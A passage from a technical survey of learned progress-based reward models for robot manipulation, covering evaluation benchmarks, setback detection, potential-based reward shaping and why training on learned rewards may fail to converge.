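where $d_i$ is the difference between a frame's place in time and its place in the ranking. A value of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a robot is supposed to put a cup on a shelf but drops it halfway. The table compares an accurate progress score with one based only on elapsed time.

| Frame | What happens | Accurate score | Clock |
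|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gripper reaches the cup | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | The gripper closes on the cup | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | The cup is halfway to the shelf | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | The cup falls onto the table | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | The cup rolls onto the floor | 0 | 1.0 |

The accurate score gives the five frames, in time order, ranks of 3, 4, 5, 2 and 1, where 1 is the lowest score. The squared differences between these ranks and the frames' positions in time add up to 32, so the score's rank correlation with time is $1-192/120=-0.6$, compared with 1 for the clock.

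Ma, Hejna and colleagues meant the measure for expert demonstrations, in which each frame should be closer to the goal than the last. On those videos an accurate score gets 1, but so does one that only counts frames, so a high correlation can't show whether a reward tracks progress or only time. A low correlation is more useful as a warning about the reward, as in GVL's drawer and gear tasks, though the problem may also be in the recording. Once they trusted a reward, Ma, Hejna and colleagues used low correlations to find recordings with repeated attempts or badly placed cameras.

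*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) bases the target progress score on human annotations instead of the order of frames in time. Its dataset, ReSTEP, has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. All of them end in success, but 263 include a mistake such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Annotators mark the frames of each mistake, and a formula lowers the target score over those frames at the same rate it had been rising. If the score had been rising by 0.002 per frame and had reached 0.30, a 50-frame mistake would lower it to 0.20. The score then rises faster than before, so that the stage still ends at its usual value. The size of the drop therefore depends on how long the mistake lasted, which may differ from how much work it undid.

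Even with a better target, a rank correlation ignores the size of the errors. On the bottle task, SARM had a higher rank correlation than Wang and colleagues' own model, REMORA (0.978 against 0.959). But SARM's average error was slightly larger (0.035 against 0.033), and the slope of its score changed far more erratically.

The choice of test videos can also change which version of a reward looks best. REMORA outputs a probability for each level of progress, and Wang and colleagues tried two ways of turning these into one number, taking either the median or the peak nearest to the previous estimate. On the parcel task, where one of 196 test recordings contained a mistake, the median was marginally better. On the bottle task, where 25 of 120 did, the median's error was 0.060 and the peak's was 0.033. The tasks differ in other ways, so the mistakes may not explain this result, but testing only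 on parcels would have favored the version that did much worse on bottles.

### A benchmark of real attempts

Liang, Lin and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark in their survey, around attempts in which time passes without progress. Its 1,117 videos show five types of real robot attempting 52 tasks. The attempts come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on standard tasks, so nobody staged the failures. The videos show fewer than 250 separate attempts, because up to three cameras filmed each one and some videos reuse an attempt with a narrower instruction.

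For each task, Liang, Lin and colleagues wrote down the conditions that earn credit, such as the right object being in the right place. Models proposed the moments when a condition was met or lost, and annotators checked these against the video and added missing ones. A program then turned these moments into a reference progress score, which falls when the robot undoes something. In one attempt at putting books back, the robot swept a shelved book and the shelf off the table. The reference score for that attempt ends at 0, whereas a running count of completed actions would end at 0.25.

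Four groups of videos, the contrast suites, separate real progress from things that usually accompany it.

| Suite | Example | What a good reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The robot wipes with an empty gripper | Scores it below an attempt that cleans the table |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | An object goes into the wrong basket | Scores it below a correct placement |
| Persistence/Reversal | A shelved book falls off again | Lowers its score |
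| Visibility | The camera can't see into the drawer | Reports that it can't judge |

Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general vision-language models, and Jev 1.14, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers. They also tested a clock, which had a value-order correlation of 1.000, higher than any evaluator's, although it never detects a setback. RoboReward-4B had a correlation of 0.807 and was the worst of the specialised models at detecting setbacks. In 52 of the 153 pairs of specialised models, the model with the higher correlation was worse at detecting setbacks.

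### Finished and failed attempts

A more informative test is whether the learned reward is higher for successful attempts than for failed ones at the same task. It requires recordings of both, with each attempt labelled as a success or failure, but individual frames don't need labels.

In 28 of the benchmark's tasks, some attempts got further than others. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of these tasks, compared with 75% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model, and 44% for a random choice. *TOPReward* did worse than chance, at 38%, but the comparison is unfair because the benchmark used *TOPReward*'s rescaled scores, which aren't meant for comparing different attempts.

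Final scores also picked out successes well from the whole collection. All of the attempts in Robometer's highest-scoring tenth were fully completed, compared with 93% in RoboReward's top tenth and 47% in a random selection.

The average doesn't show how a reward scores complete failures. Liang, Lin and colleagues took 33 attempts that achieved nothing and counted how many scored at least as high as the median success at the same task. The share was 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 21% for Robometer and 58% for ProcVLM, a model that lists the remaining actions before it estimates progress. A score threshold high enough to remove these failures would also discard half of the successes.

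### Detecting setbacks

To test an evaluator's scores during an attempt, the benchmark compares frames one second apart, using the 17,381 intervals in which the reference score changed. The reference score fell in 1,702 of them (9.8%) and rose in the rest. The evaluator should predict the direction of each change.

Plain accuracy would be misleading, because an evaluator that always answered "rising" would be right 90% of the time. Liang, Lin and colleagues therefore report F1 for falls, which combines two proportions. Recall is the share of real falls that the evaluator detects, and precision is the share of its predicted falls that are real. F1 is

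$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect evaluator and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0. Robometer-4B has a precision of 0.181 and a recall of 0.263, which give an F1 of 0.214. An evaluator that predicted a fall every time would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.098, for an F1 of about 0.18. The last column of the table is calculated from the precision and recall.

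| Evaluator | Recall | Precision | F1 on falls | False alarms per 100 real falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 0.044 | 0.209 | 0.072 | 17 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.263 | 0.181 | 0.214 | 119 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.268 | 0.276 | 0.272 | 70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs | 0.355 | 0.326 | 0.340 | 73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequences | 0.244 | 0.736 | 0.366 | 9 |

Apart from RoboReward's, these were among the better results, but no evaluator detected setbacks reliably. RoboReward left its grade unchanged in 73% of the intervals, because its five-grade scale is too coarse to register most changes. Most specialised models had the opposite problem, and half of them predicted a fall in at least a quarter of the intervals in which the robot was making progress. The test leaves out intervals in which nothing changed, so the table doesn't count false alarms while the robot was waiting.

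The general models were tested with two forms of question. In the pair form, the model receives two frames and classifies the later one as closer to or further from the goal. In the sequence form, it receives the whole video and gives every frame a percentage. All seven models detected more of the falls with the pair form and raised fewer false alarms with the sequence form. The results therefore depend partly on the form of the question, and those for one form may not carry over to the other.

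A single F1 score also combines different kinds of setback. About half of the falls marked the end of a failed attempt at some step, and 41% followed a drop or a failed release. Only 66 falls, from seven attempts, involved the robot losing something it had already achieved. Robometer detected 55% of those, well above its usual rate, while RoboReward detected none. VLAC-Cut detected 15%, although it had the best F1 of the specialised models that used one camera. When the robot knocked over the bookshelf, the scores from five of the nine evaluators plotted in the survey dropped to 0.05 or below, but VLAC-Cut's score ended higher than before. Seven attempts are too few to rank the models firmly on this kind of setback.

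### Wrong objects and missing effects

A robot can grasp, carry and release an object perfectly and still put it in the wrong place, as in one of the benchmark's videos, where a product lands in the wrong basket. The progress score from Claude Opus 5.5, a general model from Anthropic, rose to the maximum. Scores from several specialised models dipped at release and then rose again. Of the models shown, only VLAC-Cut gave a final score near zero.

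The general models did much worse on wrong destinations than on drops. In the sequence form, they detected 12 to 39% of the falls after a drop or failed release, but at most 6% of the 54 falls after a wrong placement. In the pair form, they detected 4 to 35% of the wrong placements, hardly more often than they predicted falls in general. Robometer detected wrong placements more often than its usual rate of predicting falls, but no evaluator detected more than half of them. Detecting a wrong placement requires checking the basket against the instruction, whereas a dropped object looks wrong in any task.

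Final scores gave a clearer separation than step-by-step scores. Of the 34 failed attempts in the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites, GPT-6.1 Sol gave two a final score at least as high as that of the median success, Robometer three and VLAC-Cut 17. VLAC-Cut had responded correctly to the wrong-basket video but was still among the evaluators that more often overrated failures, so a single video is weak evidence about a reward.

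This check takes less work if it reuses existing recordings with different instructions. Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey that the same video should score differently when the goal changes, and that a reward that ignores the instruction can still produce a smooth, believable curve. Liang, Lin and colleagues tried a subtle form of this test on 322 moments when the robot had completed only part of the task, such as placing one of several objects. A reward should score such a moment higher when the instruction asks only for that part than when it asks for the whole task. The general models did so in 68 to 90% of cases with the sequence form. VLAC-Cut did so in only 39%, and the four versions of Robo-Dopamine, which score the change between two images, did so in 29 to 38%.

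The test is useful for detecting wrong-object failures when the new instruction changes only the object or the destination, because an instruction for an unrelated task is easier to reject.

### When the camera misses the result

A reward can only reflect what the camera records, and more than a third of the benchmark's videos show the decisive evidence only partly or not at all. To measure the effect, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 26 evaluators on good and poor views of the same attempts, scoring each by the average of its F1 for rises and its F1 for falls. This score was lower with the poor view for 24 evaluators, and for 15 it dropped by at least 0.04.

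In one successful attempt, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which faced the front of the drawer. The low score is cautious, but a robot trained on it would learn that the attempt had failed. In other cases, evaluators gave credit for progress that the video could not have shown. Liang, Lin and colleagues had 22 videos that showed no evidence of the task. In the pair form, six of the seven general models still predicted a rise in 55 to 99% of the intervals. In the sequence form, the general models' scores stayed almost flat.

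No evaluator in the study could indicate that its view was insufficient. This is partly a limit of the test, because the pair question allowed only "rise" or "fall" as an answer, and the sequence question required a number for every frame. A general model might well give "can't tell" as its answer if the question allowed it, but the specialised models always return a score. An unchanged score is ambiguous, since it can mean that the robot has stalled or that the camera shows nothing relevant.

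More cameras help if the evaluator can use them. On the 205 clips with frame pairs from three cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it received the pairs from all three at once. The versions of Robo-Dopamine also improved when each camera had its own input slot. However, their predictions changed with the choice of main camera, as did those of the other specialised models that accept several views. Anyone with two cameras can check for this sensitivity by scoring every attempt from both and looking for large disagreements, although the scores from two poor views might agree and still be wrong.

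### Attempts that people would reject

A policy can complete a task and still do it badly. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested whether rewards rank pairs of attempts as people do. They used the human scores from RoboArena, where several policies try the same task. They summed the reward over all the steps of each attempt, then measured the share of pairs that these totals put in the same order as the evaluator's scores. Guessing would give 0.5.

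They tested ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine on seven kinds of task. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 0.6 range for turning objects and pouring, and from 0.52 (barely better than chance) to 0.62 for using tools, such as erasing a whiteboard.

Adding up the rewards may account for some of the disagreement. Suppose one robot gets halfway and stays there, with a progress score of 0.5 for 100 steps, and another finishes in 40 steps. The first total is 50, and the second can't exceed 40 even if every step scores 1. Comparing final scores would avoid this. But unequal lengths don't explain the individual mistakes. In a recording from Tian and colleagues' laboratory, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three rewards stayed high. In another recording, nuts spilled beside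 a plate while the scores of GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

The three models had learned little from failures of this kind, so Tian and colleagues gave GVL examples in its prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made no significant difference. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing, but did little for tool use. Also giving GVL a score for each step of a failed attempt raised agreement on these harder tasks by about 10%.

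Nobody had scored those steps by hand, so Tian and colleagues had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times. They kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had, and used the worse attempt's scores as the example. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the result applies best to a laboratory that has already recorded failures of its own task. The result is also about prompting, and training on failures could have a larger or smaller effect.

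### Real and synthetic failures

Tian and colleagues want laboratories and companies to publish the failed attempts they now delete. Most robot datasets are made for imitation learning, so their collectors keep the successes. Producing failures on purpose takes robot time and can break things, but testing and ordinary use already produce many failures.

General models have already seen plenty of accidents on the internet, but Tian and colleagues answer that such footage rarely shows a robot or comes with a person's judgement of how bad the mistake was. To the objection that cameras miss forces and touch, they reply that people also judged these attempts from the outside and noticed mistakes that the rewards failed to detect. It is very hard to know how often a reward would accept a failure when there are only successes to learn from, which is a problem for the proposal to leave the data alone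 and have rewards output uncertainty estimates.

A simulator can produce thousands of synthetic failures, such as drops and collisions, without damaging anything, and can record exactly when each one happened. Editing successful videos takes even less work, and rewinding them helped both ReWiND and SARM. However, a model may learn to recognise the editing. Zhang and colleagues warn that implausible failures leave traces that a policy could later exploit.

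Results on RRM-Bench-1K partly support each side. VLAC-Cut, which learned from recordings that included real failures and recoveries, had the best F1 on falls among the specialised single-camera models. But it missed most lost achievements and gave too much credit to half of the failures in two suites, so real failures alone were not enough. Collecting more failures at random would also yield few wrong placements, which made up only 3% of the benchmark's setbacks.

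For wrong placements, altered instructions like RoboReward's seem a better source of examples, provided that they change only the destination. This doesn't work for spills and collisions, because rewording an instruction can't turn a clean pour into a messy one. Tian and colleagues want both real and synthetic failures, and would use the real ones to improve the simulators that produce the synthetic ones.

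### Matching the use to the accuracy

Filtering recordings is the least demanding use because the reward only has to score good attempts above bad ones, and the best final scores already do this well. But the share of failures among the kept recordings also depends on how many attempts succeeded. Suppose a filter keeps everything that scores at least as high as the median success, and 9% of failures also reach that level, as with Robometer on the 34 difficult failures. If half of 1,000 attempts succeeded, the filter keeps 250 successes and 45 failures. If only 50 succeeded, it keeps 25 successes and about 86 failures. Recordings from an early policy that rarely succeeds therefore need a much stricter filter than recordings from a good policy.

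Monitoring a robot while it works requires responding promptly to setbacks. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given pairs of frames, it detected about a third of the setbacks, and two out of three of its alarms were false. It raised far fewer false alarms when given the frames as a sequence, but it received the whole video at once, and a live monitor wouldn't have the later frames. A monitor with the pairwise error rates could alert a person to check the robot, but it would be a poor basis for stopping the robot automatically. The benchmark's test is somewhat stricter than this use requires, because a monitor that misses the second in which a cup falls may still detect a few seconds later that the gripper is empty.

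Step-by-step reward needs the most accuracy. Robometer predicted a rise in 74% of the intervals in which the robot was losing progress. If a robot received 1 for every predicted rise and lost 1 for every predicted fall, it would gain an average of about 0.48 in each of these intervals. Training would normally also use the size of each predicted change, which could make the problem better or worse. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that no evaluator they tested is accurate enough for step-by-step reward.

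Robots have nevertheless learned from such rewards, including Robometer's. In those experiments, the policy usually succeeded some of the time before practice, and training also used a success signal or ended the attempt when the model detected success. Zhang and colleagues caution that a better policy doesn't show the reward measured progress correctly, since the starting policy and the training method also affect the result.

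Liang, Lin and colleagues suggest giving a reward more influence in steps. Developers would first use it to choose between actions that a policy proposes, then to reject behaviour already known to be bad, and then to guide small updates to the policy. Full training would come last, because a policy in training moves away from the recorded attempts on which the developers checked the reward.

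## Why training on a learned reward may not converge

Training has converged when further practice hardly changes the policy, ideally because the robot now completes the task reliably. Training on a score that ranks recorded attempts well can still fail to produce a stable, reliable policy. The robot may stop just short of the goal, repeat part of the task, or keep changing its behaviour without improving. If the reward model also keeps learning, the robot can lose a skill it has learned. Some of these failures come from how the software turns a progress score into a reward, and would occur even if every score were accurate.

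### Lingering and looping

The simplest way to turn a score into a reward is to give the robot its current score at every step. Suppose a robot has a score of 0.9 and the episode ends as soon as it succeeds. If it stays at 0.9 for 100 steps, it earns 90. If it finishes at step 20, it earns 0.9 for 19 steps and 1 for the last, or 18.1 in total. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are about 57 and 16, so the robot learns not to finish. When this happens, the average score is high and episodes run to the time limit, but few succeed.

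Robometer removes the incentive to linger by subtracting 1 from the score. XIRL's reward is never positive, so the robot also gains nothing by waiting. Another solution is to let the episode run for a fixed time even after success. The robot that finishes at step 20 then earns 1 for each of the remaining 80 steps, for a total of 98.1, compared with 90 for hovering.

With negative rewards, a robot may learn to fail early if failure, as well as success, can end an episode. A robot that stays at a score of 0.2 would lose 0.8 at each step, or 80 over 100 steps. If it triggered a safety stop at step 5, it would lose only 4. A growing number of very short, failed episodes is a sign of this problem.

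A second conversion rewards the robot only when its score rises. A robot at 0.5 can earn another 0.5 by finishing the task. But if it isn't penalized for losing progress, it can move from 0.5 to 0.7 and back repeatedly, earning 0.2 each time. Three such cycles earn 0.6, which is more than it would get by finishing. Looping shows up as an episode whose total reward is larger than a single completion could earn.

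This has happened in practice. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, cites a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

### Potential-based shaping

Loops stop paying if the robot loses as much reward on the way down as it gained on the way up. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact form this needs to take. Every state $s$ gets a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which could be a progress score. The software then adds a shaping reward to the task's ordinary reward at each step,

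$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up these rewards over an episode that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_N$:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Without discounting, going from a potential of 0.5 to 0.7 and back earns 0.2 and then loses 0.2.

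With a discount rate of 0.99, the same loop loses about 0.01, but this doesn't penalize looping, because the shaping rewards in an endless episode from a state with potential 0.5 always add up to −0.5. A two-step loop loses 0.00995 and delays the rewards after it, which discounts their sum from −0.5 to −0.49005, so the total is still −0.5.

Klassen's slides also give the proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

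$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets, gives

$$Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s')+F(s,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\big].$$

This is the same equation for the task with shaping, so the action values in that task are $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Shaping therefore changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The argument holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

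Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original reward, except rescaling it, can give a worse policy a higher total reward in some environments.

Even a poor progress score, when used as a potential, therefore doesn't change which policy is best, although it may slow the search for that policy. The ideal potential is the expected return under the best policy. With that potential, the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the robot could choose well by looking one step ahead. VIP's distance, trained as a value function, is an attempt to learn such a potential.

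### Differences alone define no task

Shaping preserves the task that the ordinary reward defines, but a robot that learns only from video may have no ordinary reward. If the episode never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero, and the total discounted shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the robot does.

Suppose a robot starts at a potential of 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.99. If it never moves, it loses 0.002 at every step, for a discounted total of −0.2. If it completes the task in a single step, it earns $0.99-0.2=0.79$. It then loses 0.01 at every step because its potential stays at 1, and these losses have a discounted sum of −0.99, so its total is also −0.2. All policies are equally good, as they would be if the reward were zero everywhere. During training, the estimated return settles near minus the starting potential while the robot's behaviour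 drifts.

VIP and LIV avoid this tie because they use the plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. In an endless episode with discounting, this has the same effect as rewarding the robot with $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ at each step, apart from a constant, so it favours reaching a high score early and staying there. With $\gamma=0.99$, a loop between 0.5 and 0.7 earns 0.002 per cycle, but staying at 0.7 or finishing earns more.

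Ending the episode also breaks the tie, because the total then includes the final score. With the full shaping formula and a start at 0.2, finishing at step 20 with a score of 1 is worth $0.99^{20}-0.2=0.62$. Hovering at 0.9 until a time limit of 100 steps is worth only 0.13, so the robot now has a reason to finish soon.

However, the learned score now helps define the task, so its errors matter again. In an example from Grześ, an agent can end an episode in either of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100+10\gamma$ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the first state, which is the wrong one, whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

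His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. A robot hovering at 0.9 when time runs out then loses 0.9 at the last step. This restores the guarantee, but the shaping rewards again add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy, so they don't favor any of them. Another reward has to define the task, such as a reward of 1 for success, which discounting makes worth more the earlier it comes. Several methods, including SPIRAL, combine such a reward with a progress score. But the success signal has to come from a person, a sensor or another learned model, and that model can be wrong too.

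### Learning from SOLE-R1 alone

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot with no initial skill could learn from a progress score, without a success signal or demonstrations. At each time step, the reward model, a version of Qwen3-VL 8B, receives the instruction, the first frame, some recent frames and its own previous score. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, whether the change helps and what remains to be done, then gives a progress score from −100 to 100.

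The reward is that score, limited to a set range and rescaled. Schroeder and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping but found the score itself sufficient. On their real robot arm, every episode lasted 20 steps, so finishing early didn't cut off the reward.

They trained the model on 1.2 million explanations based on 41,000 videos. For simulated videos, they inserted random actions into successful demonstrations. Some of these attempts failed, while others recovered and rejoined the demonstration. They computed the progress labels from the simulator's distances between the gripper and the object and between the object and its goal. They spread the failures evenly over the steps of each type of task. For pick-and-place, the failures ranged from never approaching the object to not putting it down. For real videos, which had no simulator data, they based the labels on frame order and reversed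 some stretches, as in ReWiND.

After learning to write the explanations, the model was then trained with reinforcement learning to predict progress, with smaller rewards for larger errors. This second stage mattered because the progress score is only a few characters at the end of a long answer, so ordinary training on the text gives it little weight. Robots learned more reliably from the model trained in both stages than from one trained only in the first.

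In the main experiment, policies started with random movements and practised 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real arm. Those trained on SOLE-R1's score reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks. With GPT-5 as the reward model, policies reached that level on seven tasks, and with Gemini 3 Pro, on five. Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND produced almost no success outside Meta-World. This doesn't contradict Robometer's results with real arms, because those arms started with a policy that already succeeded 20% of the time.

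The test was lenient in that Schroeder and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the robot met the condition at any moment. A policy that reached the goal and then left it, for example by lifting a can only briefly, would have passed. They ran training three times for each simulated task and only once for each real task.

The score also helped a policy that already had some skill, but only a little. In a cluttered simulated scene with an ambiguous instruction, practice with the score raised success from 2% to a median of 12%. Practice with a reward for success alone produced no improvement.

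### Reward hacking and weak signals

To find out why the remaining tasks failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared two measurements for each trained policy. Perceived success is the reward model's highest progress estimate in an episode, averaged over episodes. True success is the same average computed from the simulator's own reward or, on the real arm, from measured results.

If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has learned behaviour that the reward model overrates. This is reward hacking, and it was the usual failure with GPT-5 and the Gemini models. Training may well converge, but on the wrong task. If both are low, the failure is signal-limited, meaning the reward is too flat or too noisy to learn from. Most of SOLE-R1's failures were signal-limited. Robots hovered near an object, tapped a handle repeatedly or kept regrasping, while the score stayed low.

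The researchers also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure to one main type of error.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a contact or another brief change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for appearance, such as a gripper near a handle | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% |
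| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

SOLE-R1 most often errs by giving a robot less reward than it should. For example, a latch may open between two frames, or the gripper may hide whether it is holding anything. SOLE-R1 tends to give a low score when it is uncertain, which makes it harder to exploit, but a robot that has nearly grasped an object may receive no more reward than one that hasn't tried.

A flat reward stops learning because it doesn't show which trials were better. In PI², the algorithm from the 2017 door experiment, ten trials with the same score would each get a weight of 0.1, and the new command would be the average of ten random variations. The door-opening arm's head start made this unlikely, because in most rounds some trials would have scored higher than others.

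Noise has a similar effect even when the average score is right. Suppose one attempt should score 0.02 higher than another, but each score has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The better attempt then gets the higher score only 56% of the time. Averaging 100 scores for each kind of attempt would raise this to 92%, but the robot would need far more practice. Averaging wouldn't help if the model made the same mistake every time, for example because the gripper always blocked the camera.

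Shaping can make the reward noisier from one step to the next. If a step advances the task by 0.01 and each score has an independent error of 0.05, the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.07, seven times the real change. Most of these errors cancel over a whole episode, but they still affect a learning algorithm that updates from single steps. This may be one reason SOLE-R1's plain score was good enough, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

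The two kinds of failure require different changes to the reward model. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version without written explanations, its scores had long flat stretches, and more of the failures were signal-limited. When they removed the attempts with random actions and kept only successful and reversed videos, reward hacking increased. Robots learned to hover near objects or hide a failure from the camera, so reversed videos alone had not taught the model enough about failure. Removing the general training on spatial relations and changes between images also increased reward hacking and lowered overall success.

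Speed limits how much a robot can learn from such a model. SOLE-R1 takes about one second per frame, compared with about nine for GPT-5 at the time of the experiment. The real robot took about 1,500 actions an hour, and the SOLE-R1 runs stopped after two hours, or about 3,000 actions. If the signal were so weak that averaging out the noise took a hundred repetitions, those repetitions would use up most of the 3,000 actions.

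### Rewards that move during training

A fixed reward model can't adapt when the policy reaches states unlike those the model was trained on. Adversarial reward learning instead updates the reward as the robot practises. In GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a discriminator gives a higher reward the more the robot's behaviour looks like the demonstrator's. VICE (variational inverse control with events) applies a similar idea to examples of successful outcomes, so it works without complete demonstrations.

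The policy and the reward can then chase each other. Suppose demonstrators grip a door handle from above half the time and from below the other half. A fully trained discriminator gives a behaviour the value

$$D=\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_\pi},$$

where $p_E$ is how often the demonstrators do it and $p_\pi$ is how often the robot does. If the robot always grips from above, that grip has a value of $0.5/1.5=0.33$, while gripping from below has a value of 1. If the robot switches completely to the lower grip, the values swap, and it has a reason to switch back. Neither grip is better, but the reward keeps changing. If the robot does use each grip half the time, both values are 0.5. The reward is then flat, and nothing in it holds the robot to that behaviour.

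Smaller policy updates would reduce such swings, as would training the discriminator on older rollouts as well as the latest ones. Scoring a fixed set of recordings after every update is a simple way to detect whether the reward is changing. If their scores change while the robot's success rate doesn't, a rise in average reward is weak evidence that the policy has improved.

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, use a more gradual update. Their network receives the first image of an attempt, the current image and a picture of the goal. It predicts progress as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and learns from the relative position of frames in successful videos. The reward is

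$$r=\mu-0.4\,H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the curve, which grows with its width. This makes uncertain predictions worth less. The penalty is large, since a curve four times as wide loses 0.55, more than half of the whole progress scale. A robot could therefore gain as much by moving to a view that the network finds familiar as by completing half the task.

During practice, the network also trains on frames from the robot's own attempts. The target for each frame is 0.9 times the network's current prediction, a method Ayalew and colleagues call push-back. A prediction of 0.8 gets a target of 0.72, and if training reaches that, the next target is about 0.65. Meanwhile, the network keeps training on the demonstrations with their original labels.

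Suppose an image should have a score of 0.9 and appears equally often in demonstrations and in the robot's attempts. If both count equally and the uncertainty stays the same, its score settles at $0.9/1.1=0.82$. It would settle at 0.45 in the goal proximity method from 2021, which gave every robot frame a target of 0. Push-back therefore lowers the scores of a robot that is doing well by less than that method does. But if an image never appears in the demonstrations, they can't keep its score up. After ten complete rounds of push-back, a score of 0.8 would fall to 0.28, even if the image showed a good way of doing the task.

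Ayalew and colleagues compared PROGRESSOR with other methods, including GAIL and *Rank2Reward*, on six Meta-World tasks, using 100 successful demonstrations of each task and five training runs. In drawer opening and hammering, policies trained with PROGRESSOR earned more of the simulator's reward than those trained with any other method after only 10% of training. In door opening and peg insertion, PROGRESSOR performed well, while nearly all the other methods failed.

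Removing push-back made the results worse, especially on the door and hammer tasks. But on the task of reaching a position, push-back seems to have hurt performance. The policy reached a high success rate after a tenth of the practice, and then its return declined. The decline was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the updates kept penalising behaviour that already resembled the demonstrations. They suggest varying the factor of 0.9 during training but didn't test this. The evidence for push-back is limited to simulation, because their real-robot experiments used a fixed reward, and only to weight recorded demonstrations.

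*ProgAgent* (2026) uses a related update for a robot that learns a series of tasks. It moves predictions for the robot's own attempts towards a mean of zero with high uncertainty, whereas PROGRESSOR's push-back uses a target with low uncertainty. High uncertainty seems more accurate for an unfamiliar state, which may be good or bad. But the update could also make the reward flat if it were applied to the robot's successful attempts too.

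A score that changes during training does less damage when it is used as a potential. Grześ notes that his results also apply when the potential changes during learning, so a separate success reward can keep the best policy fixed while the score is updated. However, the software has to subtract the same value when the robot leaves a state as it added when the robot reached it. If it added 0.7, it has to subtract 0.7, even if an update has since changed that state's score to 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 would leave an extra reward of 0.2 that came only from the update.

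Freezing the reward, as in the experiments with SOLE-R1 and Robometer, gives the policy a fixed target, but the policy can then exploit any error it finds for the rest of training. As a compromise, SPIRAL adapts its reward model once and then freezes it, though the paper doesn't compare a frozen reward with one that keeps changing.

### One image in two stages

Another problem remains even with a fixed and accurate reward model if its score depends only on the current image. Suppose a robot has to take a cup from a shelf, rinse it and return it to the same place. The first and last images may be identical, but the correct scores are 0 and 1. If the robot returns along the same path, the images in between also repeat, and one that should score 0.2 on the way to the sink should score 0.8 on the way back.

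No function of the image can give both values. A network trained with squared error would learn their average, which is 0.5 along the whole path, so the robot would get a constant reward. Shaping doesn't help, because the start and the end have the same potential. Without discounting, a robot that rinses the cup and one that never moves both earn a total of zero.

The solution is to include what has already happened in the state. Ng and colleagues did this in an experiment, described in Klassen's slides, in which an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. They added the number of collected flags, $n$, to the agent's position. One of their potentials was

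$$\Phi=-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t,$$

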